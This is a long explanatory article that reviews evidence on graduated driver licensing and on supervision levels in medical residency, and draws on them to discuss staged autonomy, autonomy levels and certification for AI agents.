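# Lessons from graduated driver licensing and medical residency for expanding AI agent autonomy in stages

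## What are graduated licensing, supervised residency and staged autonomy?

In graduated driver licensing, medical residency and staged autonomy, a newcomer starts under close supervision or narrow limits and gains more freedom in steps by meeting set conditions. Governments use graduated licensing for new drivers, and hospitals use residency to train doctors in a specialty. Staged autonomy applies the same approach to AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf.

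In all three systems, a trigger is the condition for moving up a stage, such as a minimum period, a test or a clean record. Demotion is a return to closer supervision or narrower permissions after poor performance.

### Graduated driver licensing

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) requires new drivers to complete a supervised stage and a restricted stage before getting a full licence. In the learner stage, they may drive only with a qualified supervisor in the car. They usually have to pass a road test to enter the intermediate stage, in which they may drive alone but with limits, most often on night driving and carrying passengers. The full licence removes these limits.

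Those limits match the pattern of young people's crashes. *Teenagers*, Weast's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 crash over four times as often per mile driven as drivers aged 20 and older. Passengers raise the crash risk of teenage drivers but lower it for drivers aged 30 and over. In 2024, 35% of teenage driving deaths in the United States happened between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m.

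Weast separates two causes of the high crash rate: immaturity, which leads to speeding and other risky habits, and inexperience, which leaves new drivers slow to recognise hazards or unsure how to respond. People mature as they age, but they gain driving experience only by driving, so GDL systems tend to combine minimum ages with required practice.

New Zealand introduced the first graduated licensing system in 1987. According to *Vehicle and driver licensing*, an entry in the government's online encyclopedia Te Ara, a learner passes a theory test and then drives under supervision for at least six months. Passing a practical test leads to a restricted licence, the intermediate stage, which bans driving alone between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. and limits passengers. Under the original rules, each condition a driver broke could extend the restrictions by up to six months, according to *Graduated Driver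 Licensing System*, a 1987 notice in the Waimarino Bulletin.

On 25 January 2027, New Zealand will change the triggers for moving from one licence stage to the next. Under the plan in the Ministry of Transport's *Improving New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System*, drivers will no longer sit a test for the full licence, and the learner period for people under 25 will rise from six months to 12. The hazard perception part of that test will move to the restricted licence test.

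Florida became the first US state with graduated licensing on 1 July 1996. Ulmer, Preusser and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Florida's graduated licensing program on the crashes of teenage drivers*, set out its rules for drivers under 18:

- Learners had to hold their licence for six months. For the first three they could not drive at all between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m.; after that they could drive until 10 p.m.
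- A 16-year-old with an intermediate licence could not drive unsupervised from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. For a 17-year-old the ban began at 1 a.m.
- Everyone under 18 faced a strict limit on the number of traffic violations they could accumulate.

Every US state has some version of graduated driver licensing, and evaluations have found that it reduces crashes, though some versions are much stricter than others. Weast describes current best practice as a minimum age of 16 for a learner's permit and 17 for an intermediate licence, at least 70 hours of supervised practice, a restriction on night driving from 8 p.m. and a ban on all teenage passengers. In most states the rules cover only applicants younger than 18, so an adult beginner can skip the stages.

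### Medical residency

A resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training who treats patients under supervision. The attending, known as a consultant in some countries, is the senior doctor responsible for the patient and for supervising the resident.

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for the US residency programmes it accredits. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) define three degrees of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising doctor is physically present for the key parts of the patient encounter or follows it live over a telecommunication link. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is immediately available to give guidance or step in, but is not present or watching. Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

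First-year residents must start under direct supervision. The programme director and teaching doctors then delegate more to each resident based on their judgement of that resident's abilities, and senior residents supervise junior ones. The amount of supervision also depends on the patient. A resident who handles straightforward cases alone may have an attending in the room again for a complex or urgent one, which doesn't imply that the resident has done badly.

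The attending remains ultimately responsible for the patient's care, whatever the resident's level. This differs greatly from GDL, where a driver in the intermediate stage usually has nobody supervising the trip or reviewing it afterwards.

The rules give programmes wide discretion in deciding when a resident is ready. A September 2026 draft revision of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) would require each programme to write down how it assesses readiness for "conditional independence", meaning graded responsibility with defined oversight. In one of ACGME's examples, a resident must complete a procedure successfully under supervision a set number of times before doing it under indirect supervision.

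Readiness depends on the task. A resident may be fit to take a patient's history alone and still need help with a lumbar puncture. Medical educators therefore divide the work into entrustable professional activities (EPAs), units of professional work that a supervisor can hand to a trainee after judging the trainee competent to do them. The concept dates from 2005. *Entrustable professional activities and entrustment decision-making for competency-based education* (ten Cate and Hennus, 2024) recounts that educators already had long lists of the competencies a doctor should show, but critics objected that the lists did not translate directly into everyday practice. An EPA describes a piece of work, which normally calls on several of a person's competencies, such as communication skill, at once.

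ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*, give a simple example from University Medical Center Utrecht, meant for medical students on their first full-time hospital placement: the routine check-up of a stable adult patient. The student measures heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, explains each action to the patient and reports the results to the team. Applied to this check-up, the five supervision levels are:

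1. The trainee watches someone else do the check-up.
2. The trainee does it with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does it without a supervisor in the room, but one is readily available on request.
4. The trainee does it with only distant oversight and no supervisor readily available. Educators usually call this unsupervised practice.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees who are doing it.

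An entrustment decision is a judgement that a trainee may do a given activity at a given level. For the check-up, the target is level 3 before the student's second placement. To reach it, the student must have done every measurement at least five times, done each one satisfactorily at least twice while experienced staff watched, and talked through a case with a qualified professional. The permission covers only stable patients aged 18 or over, and it expires after a year without practice. Expiry works as a mild demotion, since a student can lose the permission without having made a mistake.

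Ten Cate and colleagues compare a formal entrustment decision to a driver's licence because both give lasting permission to act with less supervision. Hospital supervisors also give ad hoc permission. For example, a supervisor may let a trainee do one procedure on one patient this afternoon because a colleague who knows the case is nearby, then decide in the evening whether to allow it again tomorrow. Ad hoc permissions have no long-term consequences, but they can inform the formal decision later.

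The levels replace grades. Ten Cate (2016) points out in *Entrustment as Assessment* that each level, unlike a mark out of ten, has direct consequences for the trainee and for patient care. The numbering varies between scales. Ten Cate and colleagues place work without supervision at level 4, but it is level 5 on the scale used in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, a study of 15 residency programmes.

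### AI agents and staged autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers, an agent can act itself, so its mistakes can have effects before anyone has seen them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with a web browser, a code editor and access to the user's files has more agency, but it is less autonomous if it stops for feedback at every step.

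Their framework has five levels, each named after the user's role. In their example, the agent has the same model, tools and working environment at every level and gets the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user plans and leads the research | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
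| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and the work directly, or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking the user for preferences and expert advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Does the research and stops only for obstacles such as a missing password, or for sign-off on consequential actions | Approve or reject those actions and supply what is missing |
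| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level in the table as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The supervision levels for residents look similar, but a resident's level records a judgement about that resident. A developer can keep a very capable agent at level 1, or let a weak one run alone on a small, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues do not say that an agent should move up over time.

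Feng and colleagues suggest an autonomy certificate, which would work much like a licence. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. This is stricter than driver licensing, since drivers keep their licence when they buy a different car.

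They also sketch a test for finding an agent's level, in which help increases over time instead of decreasing as it does in residency. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the pass mark, a user helps a little in the next round and a little more in each later round until the agent passes. The level reflects the least help the agent needed to pass. A hospital could hardly assess a new resident this way, but developers can run an agent in a test environment where failures harm nobody.

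Staged autonomy means giving an AI agent limited permissions first and widening them when set conditions are met. For example, an agent that handles a company's email might at first only draft replies for an employee to send. After a month in which the employee corrected few drafts, it might send routine replies itself, and later it might be allowed to issue small refunds. If it issued a wrong refund, the company could restrict it to drafting again. In Feng and colleagues' terms, sending without approval increases the agent's autonomy, while the refund tool increases its agency. A staged scheme can widen either one, but widening both at once makes it harder to tell which change caused a later problem.

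Some writers take the idea directly from medicine. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* describes how students progress from observing to practising independently and argues that the same logic should apply to AI systems, because competence depends on context. A chatbot may be useful for practising history-taking but unsafe as the only source of feedback on a student's professional communication. Proposals to license clinical AI extend the comparison to treating patients.

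### Four ways staging could reduce harm

If crashes fall after a state adopts GDL, that alone does not show which part of the system caused the drop. A six-month learner period, for example, keeps some teenagers from driving alone while also giving them time to practise and putting an adult in the car. Staging could reduce harm in four ways: it limits exposure, gives time to learn, screens out the unready and lets a supervisor catch errors. We can sort the evidence on drivers, doctors and AI agents by these four mechanisms.

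Exposure is how much a person or system does a risky activity, and in what conditions. A 16-year-old who is at home at midnight cannot crash then, and an AI agent without access to a database cannot delete it. This protection does not depend on anyone improving or on any test being accurate. It lasts as long as the limit does, but the limit also prevents useful driving or work. If GDL only limited exposure, total crashes would fall, but crashes per mile in the same conditions would not change.

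If drivers learn from practising in easier conditions, they should have fewer crashes per mile even after the restrictions end, compared with similar drivers who never had them. Tight limits can hinder this learning, because a teenager who never drives at night gets no practice at it. Ten Cate and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where concern for patient safety has led to stricter supervision in several countries. They argue that doctors who never learned to take responsibility during training may endanger patients once they are certified and work unsupervised. On that view, close supervision may only postpone some of the harm it appears to prevent.

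How well a staged system screens people depends on what triggers the move to the next stage. A road test protects the public if the people who fail it would have crashed more often than those who pass, and if those who fail either improve or stay off the road. A waiting period screens out almost nobody, since anyone can wait. The benefit of screening is hard to measure because people who fail do not drive alone, so no one can observe how often they would have crashed.

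A supervisor can catch an error only if they notice it while they can still correct it. An attending in the operating room can stop a wrong incision, but one who reads the notes the next morning can correct a prescription and cannot undo the surgery. Feng and colleagues worry that users in the approver role will lose interest and approve whatever an AI agent proposes. The agent would then be working unsupervised in practice, even though the user formally approved its actions.

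## Does graduated driver licensing reduce crashes?

Graduated licensing reduces crashes among 16-year-olds in nearly every evaluation. Researchers disagree about how large the reduction is and whether crashes rise again at 18, when the rules stop applying in most US states.

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022) is the best-known summary of the evidence. It was written for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, and covers 34 studies of 21 programmes, 16 of them in the United States. Crash rates fell in every place studied. Although the review is dated 2022, its searches ended in 2009, so it leaves out all later research, including the dispute about 18-year-olds.

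The programmes and methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results into one estimate, so they reported medians. In the first year of a programme, 16-year-olds had 15.5% fewer crashes per head than in the year before, after adjustment for a comparison group in the same place. Injury crashes fell by 21%. Each median comes from only five studies, and the results for injury crashes ranged from a 2% fall to a 46% fall, so neither median is much use for predicting the effect in a particular state.

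Many of these studies compare crashes before and after a law took effect, so their estimates include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as safer cars, a recession or new police paperwork. In Georgia, the fatal crash rate among 16-year-old drivers was 36.8% lower in the five and a half years after the state adopted GDL than in the five and a half years before. *Graduated Driver Licensing in Georgia* also reports that this drop was twice the one among 16-year-olds nationwide, so roughly half of it might have happened without the law. That share is uncertain because other states were adopting GDL during the same years, which lowered the national rate.

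*Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) found that after GDL began in North Carolina, injury crashes fell by 34% among people who got their licence at 16 and by 33% among new drivers aged 25 to 54, who never went through the scheme. The state had introduced a new crash report form in January 2000 with different labels for injuries, and police started reporting far fewer serious ones. Without the older group for comparison, a researcher could have credited GDL with preventing a third of injury crashes.

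### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

The most important challenge to the early results came from a national study that included older teenagers, *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) used fatal crash records from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007 to compare quarters in which a state had GDL with quarters in which it had none of the main elements. A "stronger" programme limited both night driving and passengers in the intermediate stage, and a "weaker" one limited only one.

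The study measured crashes per head of population, so the benefit includes crashes avoided because teenagers stayed unlicensed and didn't drive. Its model adjusted for each state's long-term trend, unemployment, fuel use, adult crash rates, and laws on speed, seat belts and alcohol.

In the raw data, 16- to 19-year-olds under stronger programmes had 37% fewer fatal crashes than those without GDL. After adjustment, the difference was 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

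The table gives the adjusted results by age, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for weaker programmes come from a draft of the article included in Masten's doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011).

| Age of driver | Fatal crashes under stronger programmes | Fatal crashes under weaker programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% fewer (16% to 35% fewer) | 16% fewer (6% to 25% fewer) |
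| 17 | 9% fewer (17% fewer to 1% more) | 2% fewer (8% fewer to 4% more) |
| 18 | 12% more (1% to 23% more) | 10% more (3% to 18% more) |
| 19 | 5% more (2% fewer to 13% more) | No difference (8% fewer to 8% more) |
| 16 to 19 combined | 3% fewer (8% fewer to 3% more) | 1% fewer (5% fewer to 3% more) |

The fall at 16 is larger under stronger programmes than under weaker ones, as we would expect if the restrictions work. The rise at 18 is about the same under both.

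From these percentages, Masten and colleagues estimated that GDL was associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds since the first US programme began in 1996, as quoted by the medical news site MDedge. That is a net reduction of 262 crashes, so the increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

That sum leaves out 17- and 19-year-olds. The draft in Masten's dissertation includes all four ages. Its estimates are 1,780 fewer drivers in fatal crashes at 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437. About 35,000 teenage drivers were in fatal crashes in the quarters when a state had GDL, so the net reduction is around 1% by either count. The calculation uses the best estimate for each age whether or not it is statistically reliable, so the true net effect could be zero or even a small increase.

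McCartt and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) objected to the adjustment for state trends. They argued that teenage crash rates fell partly because states kept tightening their licensing rules, so removing the trend also removes some of GDL's effect. If they are right, the true fall among 16-year-olds is larger than 26% and the rise among 18-year-olds is smaller than 12%. Masten replied that the data include ten years before any state had GDL, so the trends mostly reflect other causes. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes the earlier trend would have continued.

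### Do teenagers wait until 18 to skip the scheme?

If some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid GDL, more 18-year-olds will be beginners with no limits on when they drive or whom they carry. Scott Masten told Public Radio Tulsa (2011), "We have more novices on the road at 18." The station reported that the share of California's 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007. But California didn't adopt GDL until 1998, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall GDL caused. There is no reliable national count of licensed teenagers.

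Masten and colleagues also suggested another cause, that teenagers who go through GDL may drive less at 16 and 17 and so reach 18 with less experience than earlier generations had. If teenagers are avoiding the rules, a state can extend them to older beginners, but doing so could simply move the extra crashes to a later age if the rules leave teenagers short of practice.

Foss, Masten and Martell, two of whom also co-wrote the national study, tested the first explanation in a 2014 study. They followed about 517,000 new drivers in California and 1.1 million in North Carolina for three years after each began driving alone. If GDL had produced many unprepared 18-year-old beginners, people who started at 18 should have crashed more often after GDL took effect.

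Graduated driver licensing (GDL) mostly did not raise crash rates among people who started driving at 18. Their crash rate fell by 2% in North Carolina. In California it rose by 6%, but the rate for beginners aged 25 to 54 also rose, by 4%. Under GDL, people who started at 16, 17 and 18 had similar crash rates in their first months, and those who started at 18 improved faster.

In California, people who started driving at 18 under GDL had 2.84 times the injury crash rate of beginners aged 25 to 54 in their first six months, almost the same as the ratio of 2.82 before GDL. The ratio for those who started at 16 under GDL was 2.37, and the gap between the two ages widened because 16-year-olds got safer. Foss and colleagues call the high rate at 18 a potentially important phenomenon that needs more research.

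These results don't fully answer the national study, because Foss and colleagues measured how often a person who starts driving at 18 crashes, while Masten and colleagues counted fatal crashes among all 18-year-olds, including those who had been driving for two years. If there were more 18-year-old beginners, fatal crashes at 18 would rise even if each beginner were no more dangerous than before, because beginners would be replacing experienced drivers.

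There is some sign of such a shift. After GDL, 18-year-olds went from 11% to 15% of new drivers in California and from 7% to 12% in North Carolina. Waiting to avoid the rules would produce this pattern, but so would a rise in the cost of driving or a change in the population. Foss and colleagues say their data cannot show whether GDL made anyone wait. They also cite a national survey by Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, in which young people rarely gave GDL as a reason for delaying getting a license.

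A selection effect complicates any comparison by starting age, because teenagers who start late may already have been safer, or less safe, than those who start early. They are probably less likely to have a car available, and they may have less money, less need to drive or more fear of it. Foss and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that 16-year-olds would crash as rarely as 19-year-old beginners if a state made them wait until 19.

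IIHS has concluded that GDL does not raise crash rates among older teenagers. Weast acknowledges that past studies conflict but writes that the most recent work supports this conclusion. The newest study Weast cites is about a decade old. *Impact of Georgia's teenage and adult driver responsibility act (2015)* tracked fatal crash rates in Georgia for more than 15 years after GDL began. Rates fell most among 16- and 17-year-olds and stayed level or fell among 18- and 19-year-olds.

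The Georgia data are good evidence against a large shift of crashes to older teenagers but weaker evidence against a small one, because a level crash rate can be a bad result when other drivers are getting safer. In Masten and colleagues' national data, too, the raw fatal crash rate at 18 was lower in states with GDL, and the 12% increase appeared only after they adjusted for trends and other influences.

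Foss and colleagues list another national study and one from California that also suggested an increase at older ages, and four later studies that mostly did not. A small rise at 18 is still possible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on how researchers adjust for trends, unlike the evidence that GDL protects 16-year-olds.

### Queensland and New Jersey

Two places with different age rules help show whether GDL can work for older beginners. In Queensland, Australia, nobody can drive alone before 17, and most of the rules apply to new drivers under 25. The state had graduated licensing from 1999 and tightened it in July 2007, so evaluations of the 2007 reform compare a stricter scheme with a looser one.

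Queensland's reform doubled the minimum learner period to 12 months and required 100 hours of supervised practice. In their first year of driving unsupervised, people could carry only one non-family passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. The reform also banned high-powered cars for drivers in the intermediate (provisional) stage and restricted phone use.

Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, found that crashes per licensed novice then fell by 13.1% a year. Crashes fell by 9.3% a year among provisional drivers alone and by 6.7% a year among fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29, so most of the improvement was not specific to drivers in the scheme.

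The remaining gap of 2.6 percentage points a year would still compound to about 13% fewer crashes over the five years of data after the reform. The real gap could be much smaller, because the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap. It could also be larger, because some of the 25- to 29-year-olds had come through the new scheme and may have kept some of the benefit.

The results are weaker for crashes causing death or serious injury. These crashes fell by 3.6% a year among provisional drivers and 2.4% among the older group, and novices' share of all such crashes in the state did not fall reliably. An early evaluation, *Crash effects of the new Queensland Graduated Licensing System* (Newstead and Scully, 2013), estimated a 30% reduction in fatal crashes involving novices, but it used far fewer years of data.

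The timing makes the Queensland results harder to interpret. The reform came just before the global economic downturn, which may have reduced young people's driving more than other people's, and in 2006 the police had changed how they recorded injuries. Alcohol-related crashes among novices fell by 18.6% a year, although the 2007 reform did not change the alcohol rules. Senserrick and colleagues think that the night passenger limit may also have reduced drinking and driving. That is plausible, but the fall could also mean that something other than the reform was making novices safer.

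In its *Review of Queensland's Graduated Licensing System (GLS)*, the Queensland Government accepts that the scheme has reduced crashes among new drivers. But it has begun a two-phase review because crash rates for young drivers are still too high.

New Jersey does not let anyone drive alone before 17 and applies its full GDL rules to every new driver under 21. According to Weast, its 16- and 17-year-olds have a far lower combined crash rate than those in neighbouring states with younger licensing ages, and its system also reduces crashes among 18-year-olds. We would expect the reduction at 18 if the main problem elsewhere were teenagers skipping GDL, because New Jersey teenagers cannot avoid the rules by waiting until 18. The reduction also counts against the idea that GDL leaves teenagers dangerously short of practice, because New Jersey's 18-year-olds could not start driving alone until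 17, later than in any other state.

*Comparison of older and younger novice driver crash rates (2017)* examined up to what age the restrictions should apply to new drivers. It followed just over a million people who began driving in New Jersey between 2006 and 2014. In the first three months, beginners aged 21 and over crashed substantially less than beginners aged 17 to 20, even though only the younger group had restrictions. In their first year, people who started between 18 and 20 had the highest rate of crashes with two or more passengers in the car.

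The study supports keeping GDL for beginners through age 20, but finds no compelling case for extending it to those aged 21 to 24 and no need for it at 25 or older. It shows which beginners are at risk, but not how much GDL helps, because New Jersey applied the rules to all beginners aged 18 to 20, leaving no comparison group.

*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the protocol for a new trial, cites earlier research on new drivers in Ohio. Those under 18, who had to go through GDL and take professional lessons, crashed less in their early months than people who started at 18 without the lessons. The lessons may explain the difference as much as GDL does.

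### Which rules have the best support?

The Cochrane reviewers could not say which part of GDL has the largest effect. States usually adopt several rules at once, and those with strict night limits tend to have other strict rules too. An evaluation of a single reform faces the same problem. In a 2021 follow-up on Queensland, *At what stages of licensing do graduated driver licensing systems reduce crashes?*, Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues explain that the usual comparison with older drivers does little to separate the effects of the components.

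National studies try to solve this problem by comparing states. The evidence is strongest for night limits, passenger limits and a later age for driving alone. Weast cites IIHS research in which raising the licensing age from 16 to 17 was associated with a 13% lower fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds, after accounting for the other rules.

Which version of each rule works best is much less certain. Masten's dissertation also estimated which version was associated with the largest net reduction in fatal crashes at ages 16 to 19, and several of those versions differ from the best practice Weast describes.

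| Rule | Largest net reduction in Masten's analysis | Best practice according to Weast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for the learner stage | 16 | 16 |
| Supervised practice | No required hours | At least 70 hours |
| Minimum age for driving alone | 16½ to 17 | 17 |
| Start of the night limit | 11 p.m. | 8 p.m. |
| Teenage passengers | No more than one, for at least 6 months | None |

Masten found that a learner period of nine to 12 months was also associated with a large reduction. Earlier national studies had found no benefit from a longer learner period, and Masten found none either until adjusting for separate trends in each state and age group.

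The disagreement about passengers is surprising, since a ban on all teenage passengers ought to prevent more crashes than a limit of one. Masten offers two possible reasons why the limit might work better. Teenagers may be more willing to obey a rule they find reasonable. A complete ban may also put more cars on the road, because four friends who could have travelled in two cars would need four. Masten tested neither idea. McCartt and colleagues, by contrast, found the clearest reductions under a complete ban.

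The estimated benefit of starting night limits at 11 p.m. depends heavily on which other rules the model includes. The benefit came mainly from 18-year-olds, for whom an 11 p.m. start was associated with 25% fewer fatal crashes. That reduction shrank to 8% when Masten removed the minimum age for the intermediate stage from the model, and to 1% when the age for a full licence was also removed. A state can only have an intermediate stage if it has a night or passenger limit, so the effects of these rules are hard to separate. This evidence is too weak to support a choice between 8 p.m. and 11 p.m., although the results for every start time Masten examined pointed towards fewer crashes overall.

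The evidence is weakest for required practice hours. Masten found no reduction in crashes at any age, and some requirements were associated with more fatal crashes. The most likely explanation is that the requirement has little effect on how much teenagers practice, because parents fill in the log and may give their children as much practice as they think necessary regardless of the law. Weast cites a separate IIHS study in which requiring more hours reduced insurance losses. Neither result shows whether practice itself reduces crashes.

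The clearest evidence on a single rule comes from New South Wales, Australia. In *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, Moore and Morris (2024) studied a ban on first-year drivers carrying two or more young passengers between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. According to their 2021 working paper, such trips had accounted for 3% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18% of their deaths.

Moore and Morris used daytime crashes to estimate what would have happened at night without the ban. This deals with several problems in the other studies, since a recession or safer cars should affect daytime driving too. The estimate would be misleading if the recession had cut night-time trips more than daytime ones, or if teenagers had moved their risky trips to the day.

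The ban more than halved the crashes it targeted. Purdue University (2021), where Moore works, reports that hospitalisations and deaths fell by 58%. For every 100,000 first-year drivers, there were 41 fewer hospitalisations, 98 fewer minor injuries and 164 fewer crashes with property damage. Moore and Morris conclude that this narrow rule achieved gains comparable to those of harsher rules that delay driving altogether.

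Crashes also fell earlier in the evening, when the ban did not apply. UNSW BusinessThink's *How to halve serious injuries and deaths from teenage driving accidents* reports that night-time crashes with several passengers remained lower in drivers' second and third years, when the ban no longer applied to them. The difference was no longer clear from the fourth year, but by then crash rates had fallen to a fifth of their first-year level.

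## Does graduated licensing improve driving or only reduce exposure to risk?

Graduated licensing reduces crashes mainly by limiting how much teenagers drive, especially at night. Studies that separate the amount of driving from its quality mostly find no sign that teenagers drive more safely while the rules apply. Whether they become better drivers later is less clear, since the effects of a few restrictions seem to last after the restrictions end.

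Crash rates per head can't settle the question, because they fall whether teenagers drive less or drive better. Crashes per mile would be more useful, but good mileage figures for teenagers are scarce. When US states were adopting GDL, the national travel survey ran only every five years and included too few teenagers to give reliable results for individual states. Counts of licensed drivers are a poor substitute, because GDL added new types of licence and teenagers move between them from month to month.

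### Measuring exposure with two-car crashes

*Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2008) estimated both exposure and risk from crash records alone. It adapted a method for studying drunk drivers from *Estimating the Effect of Alcohol on Driver Risk* (Levitt and Porter, 1999). If the number of drinking drivers on the road doubles, crashes between a drinking driver and a sober one double, but crashes between two drinking drivers quadruple. The mix of crashes can therefore be used to estimate how common drinking drivers are without counting them directly.

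For teenagers, the method works like this:

1. Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver. If drivers of all ages mix evenly, encounters between two teenagers, a teenager and an adult, and two adults occur in the ratio N² : 2N : 1.
2. Let θ be a teenager's chance of causing a crash in such an encounter, divided by an adult's. Either driver can cause the crash, so we add their chances together, ignoring the tiny chance that both cause it. If an adult's chance is one unit, the total is 2θ for two teenagers, θ + 1 for a mixed pair and 2 for two adults.
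3. Multiply the encounters by the chances and divide everything by two. Teen–teen, teen–adult and adult–adult crashes then occur in the ratio N²θ : N(θ + 1) : 1.

The square of the number of teen–adult crashes, divided by the product of the numbers of teen–teen and adult–adult crashes, equals (θ + 1)²/θ. N cancels out, so this ratio depends only on risk and can be used to find θ.

Suppose 80,000 crashes a year in a state are between two adult drivers. The table shows what happens if the state's teenagers halve their driving, or if they drive as much as before but halve their risk.

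| Situation | N | θ | Teen–teen crashes | Teen–adult crashes | Adult–adult crashes | (θ + 1)²/θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 3 | 600 | 16,000 | 80,000 | 5.33 |
| Half the driving | 0.025 | 3 | 150 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 5.33 |
| Half the risk | 0.05 | 1.5 | 300 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 4.17 |

Crashes involving a teenager fall in both cases, from 16,600 to 8,150 or 10,300, so from a simple count we might conclude that GDL had worked, but we wouldn't know how. We can use the last column to tell the two explanations apart. Once we know θ, we can find N by dividing teen–adult crashes by adult–adult crashes and then by θ + 1. At the starting point, 16,000 divided by 80,000 is 0.2, and dividing that by θ + 1, which is 4, gives an N of 0.05.

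The formula gives the same answer for a θ of 3 and a θ of one third, so it can't show which group is more dangerous. For teenagers this hardly matters, because other evidence shows they crash more per mile than adults.

### Do teenagers and adults mix evenly on the roads?

The method depends on equal mixing, the assumption that a driver's age does not affect whom they meet on the road. This assumption fails if teenagers tend to drive at the same times and in the same places. When a high school lets out, for example, many nearby drivers are teenagers. This clustering produces extra crashes between teenagers and lowers the value in the last column of the table, so teenagers look closer to adults in risk than they are.

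The study's own data contain clear evidence of clustering. The value of (θ + 1)²/θ cannot fall below 4, which it reaches when teenagers and adults are equally risky. States in the study averaged 714 teen–teen crashes, 10,074 teen–adult crashes and 88,320 adult–adult crashes a year, which gives a value of about 1.6. No level of teenage risk could produce that figure if drivers mixed evenly across a whole state and year.

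Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway therefore assumed equal mixing only within much smaller groups of crashes, each covering one state, one year, one hour of the day, and either weekdays or weekends. They got similar results with broader groups and when they separated urban from rural areas, which they found reassuring. But broader groups should contain more clustering, so the similar results could also mean that the smaller groups had not removed much of it.

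Clustering distorts the results less if it stays constant, because the study measures how crashes changed when states adopted GDL. But the rules could change the clustering, since a night limit alters when teenagers drive, and a passenger limit may put friends who used to share a car into several cars on the same road.

The method also leaves out single-car crashes, such as a driver running off the road, so it could miss improvements in car control or choice of speed that mostly prevented those crashes.

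### What changed in the 12 states

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway used data on police-reported crashes in 12 states between 1990 and 2005. They counted drivers aged 15 to 17 as teenagers and those older than 18 as adults. They included crashes of all severities because fatal crashes between two teenagers are rare, about one a year in an average state.

After states adopted GDL, teenage driving fell relative to adult driving, by about 5% in the daytime and 15% between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. The night-time fall came from programmes that limited night driving, and programmes without a limit had no reliable effect on how much teenagers drove. Under programmes that scored "good" on a scale based on IIHS ratings, night driving fell by about 43%. The 56% figure in the 2008 draft is a change in a logarithm reported directly as a percentage, which overstates large falls.

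The study found no reliable change in θ, the riskiness of teenage drivers, by day or by night under any type of programme. The daytime estimate for GDL as a whole was close to zero, but its margin of error allows for an improvement of roughly 10%. The estimate for "good" programmes is much less certain. It implies teenagers became about 70% riskier at night, but this could easily be due to chance. A large fall in driving alongside a large but unreliable rise in risk suggests that the model did not separate the two well in states with "good" programmes.

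The result is also slightly surprising, because a longer learner stage should put more teenage driving under supervision, which would lower average risk even if nobody drove better. Either the shift was too small to matter or the method wasn't sensitive enough to detect its effect.

The evidence that teenagers drove less is stronger than the evidence that their risk didn't change. Their driving fell most during the hours when the rules forbade it. When Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway expanded the teenage group to include 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the rules didn't cover, the drop in night-time driving under "good" programmes shrank to about 11%, as expected if the restrictions caused the drop.

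Studies using other methods reached the same conclusion. *Graduated driver licensing in Wisconsin* found that crashes per person fell by 13.8% among 16-year-olds and 6.2% among 17-year-olds, but their odds of being at fault in a crash did not change reliably relative to other drivers. If they had been driving better, we would expect them to cause a smaller share of the crashes they were in. The 16-year-olds drove in safer conditions, more often with an adult in the car and less often with two or more teenage passengers.

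*The Effectiveness of Graduated Driver Licensing in the United States* found that teenagers' crashes and mileage fell together after GDL, but the causes of those crashes stayed the same. Teenagers still lost control of the car and ran off the road more often than adults did.

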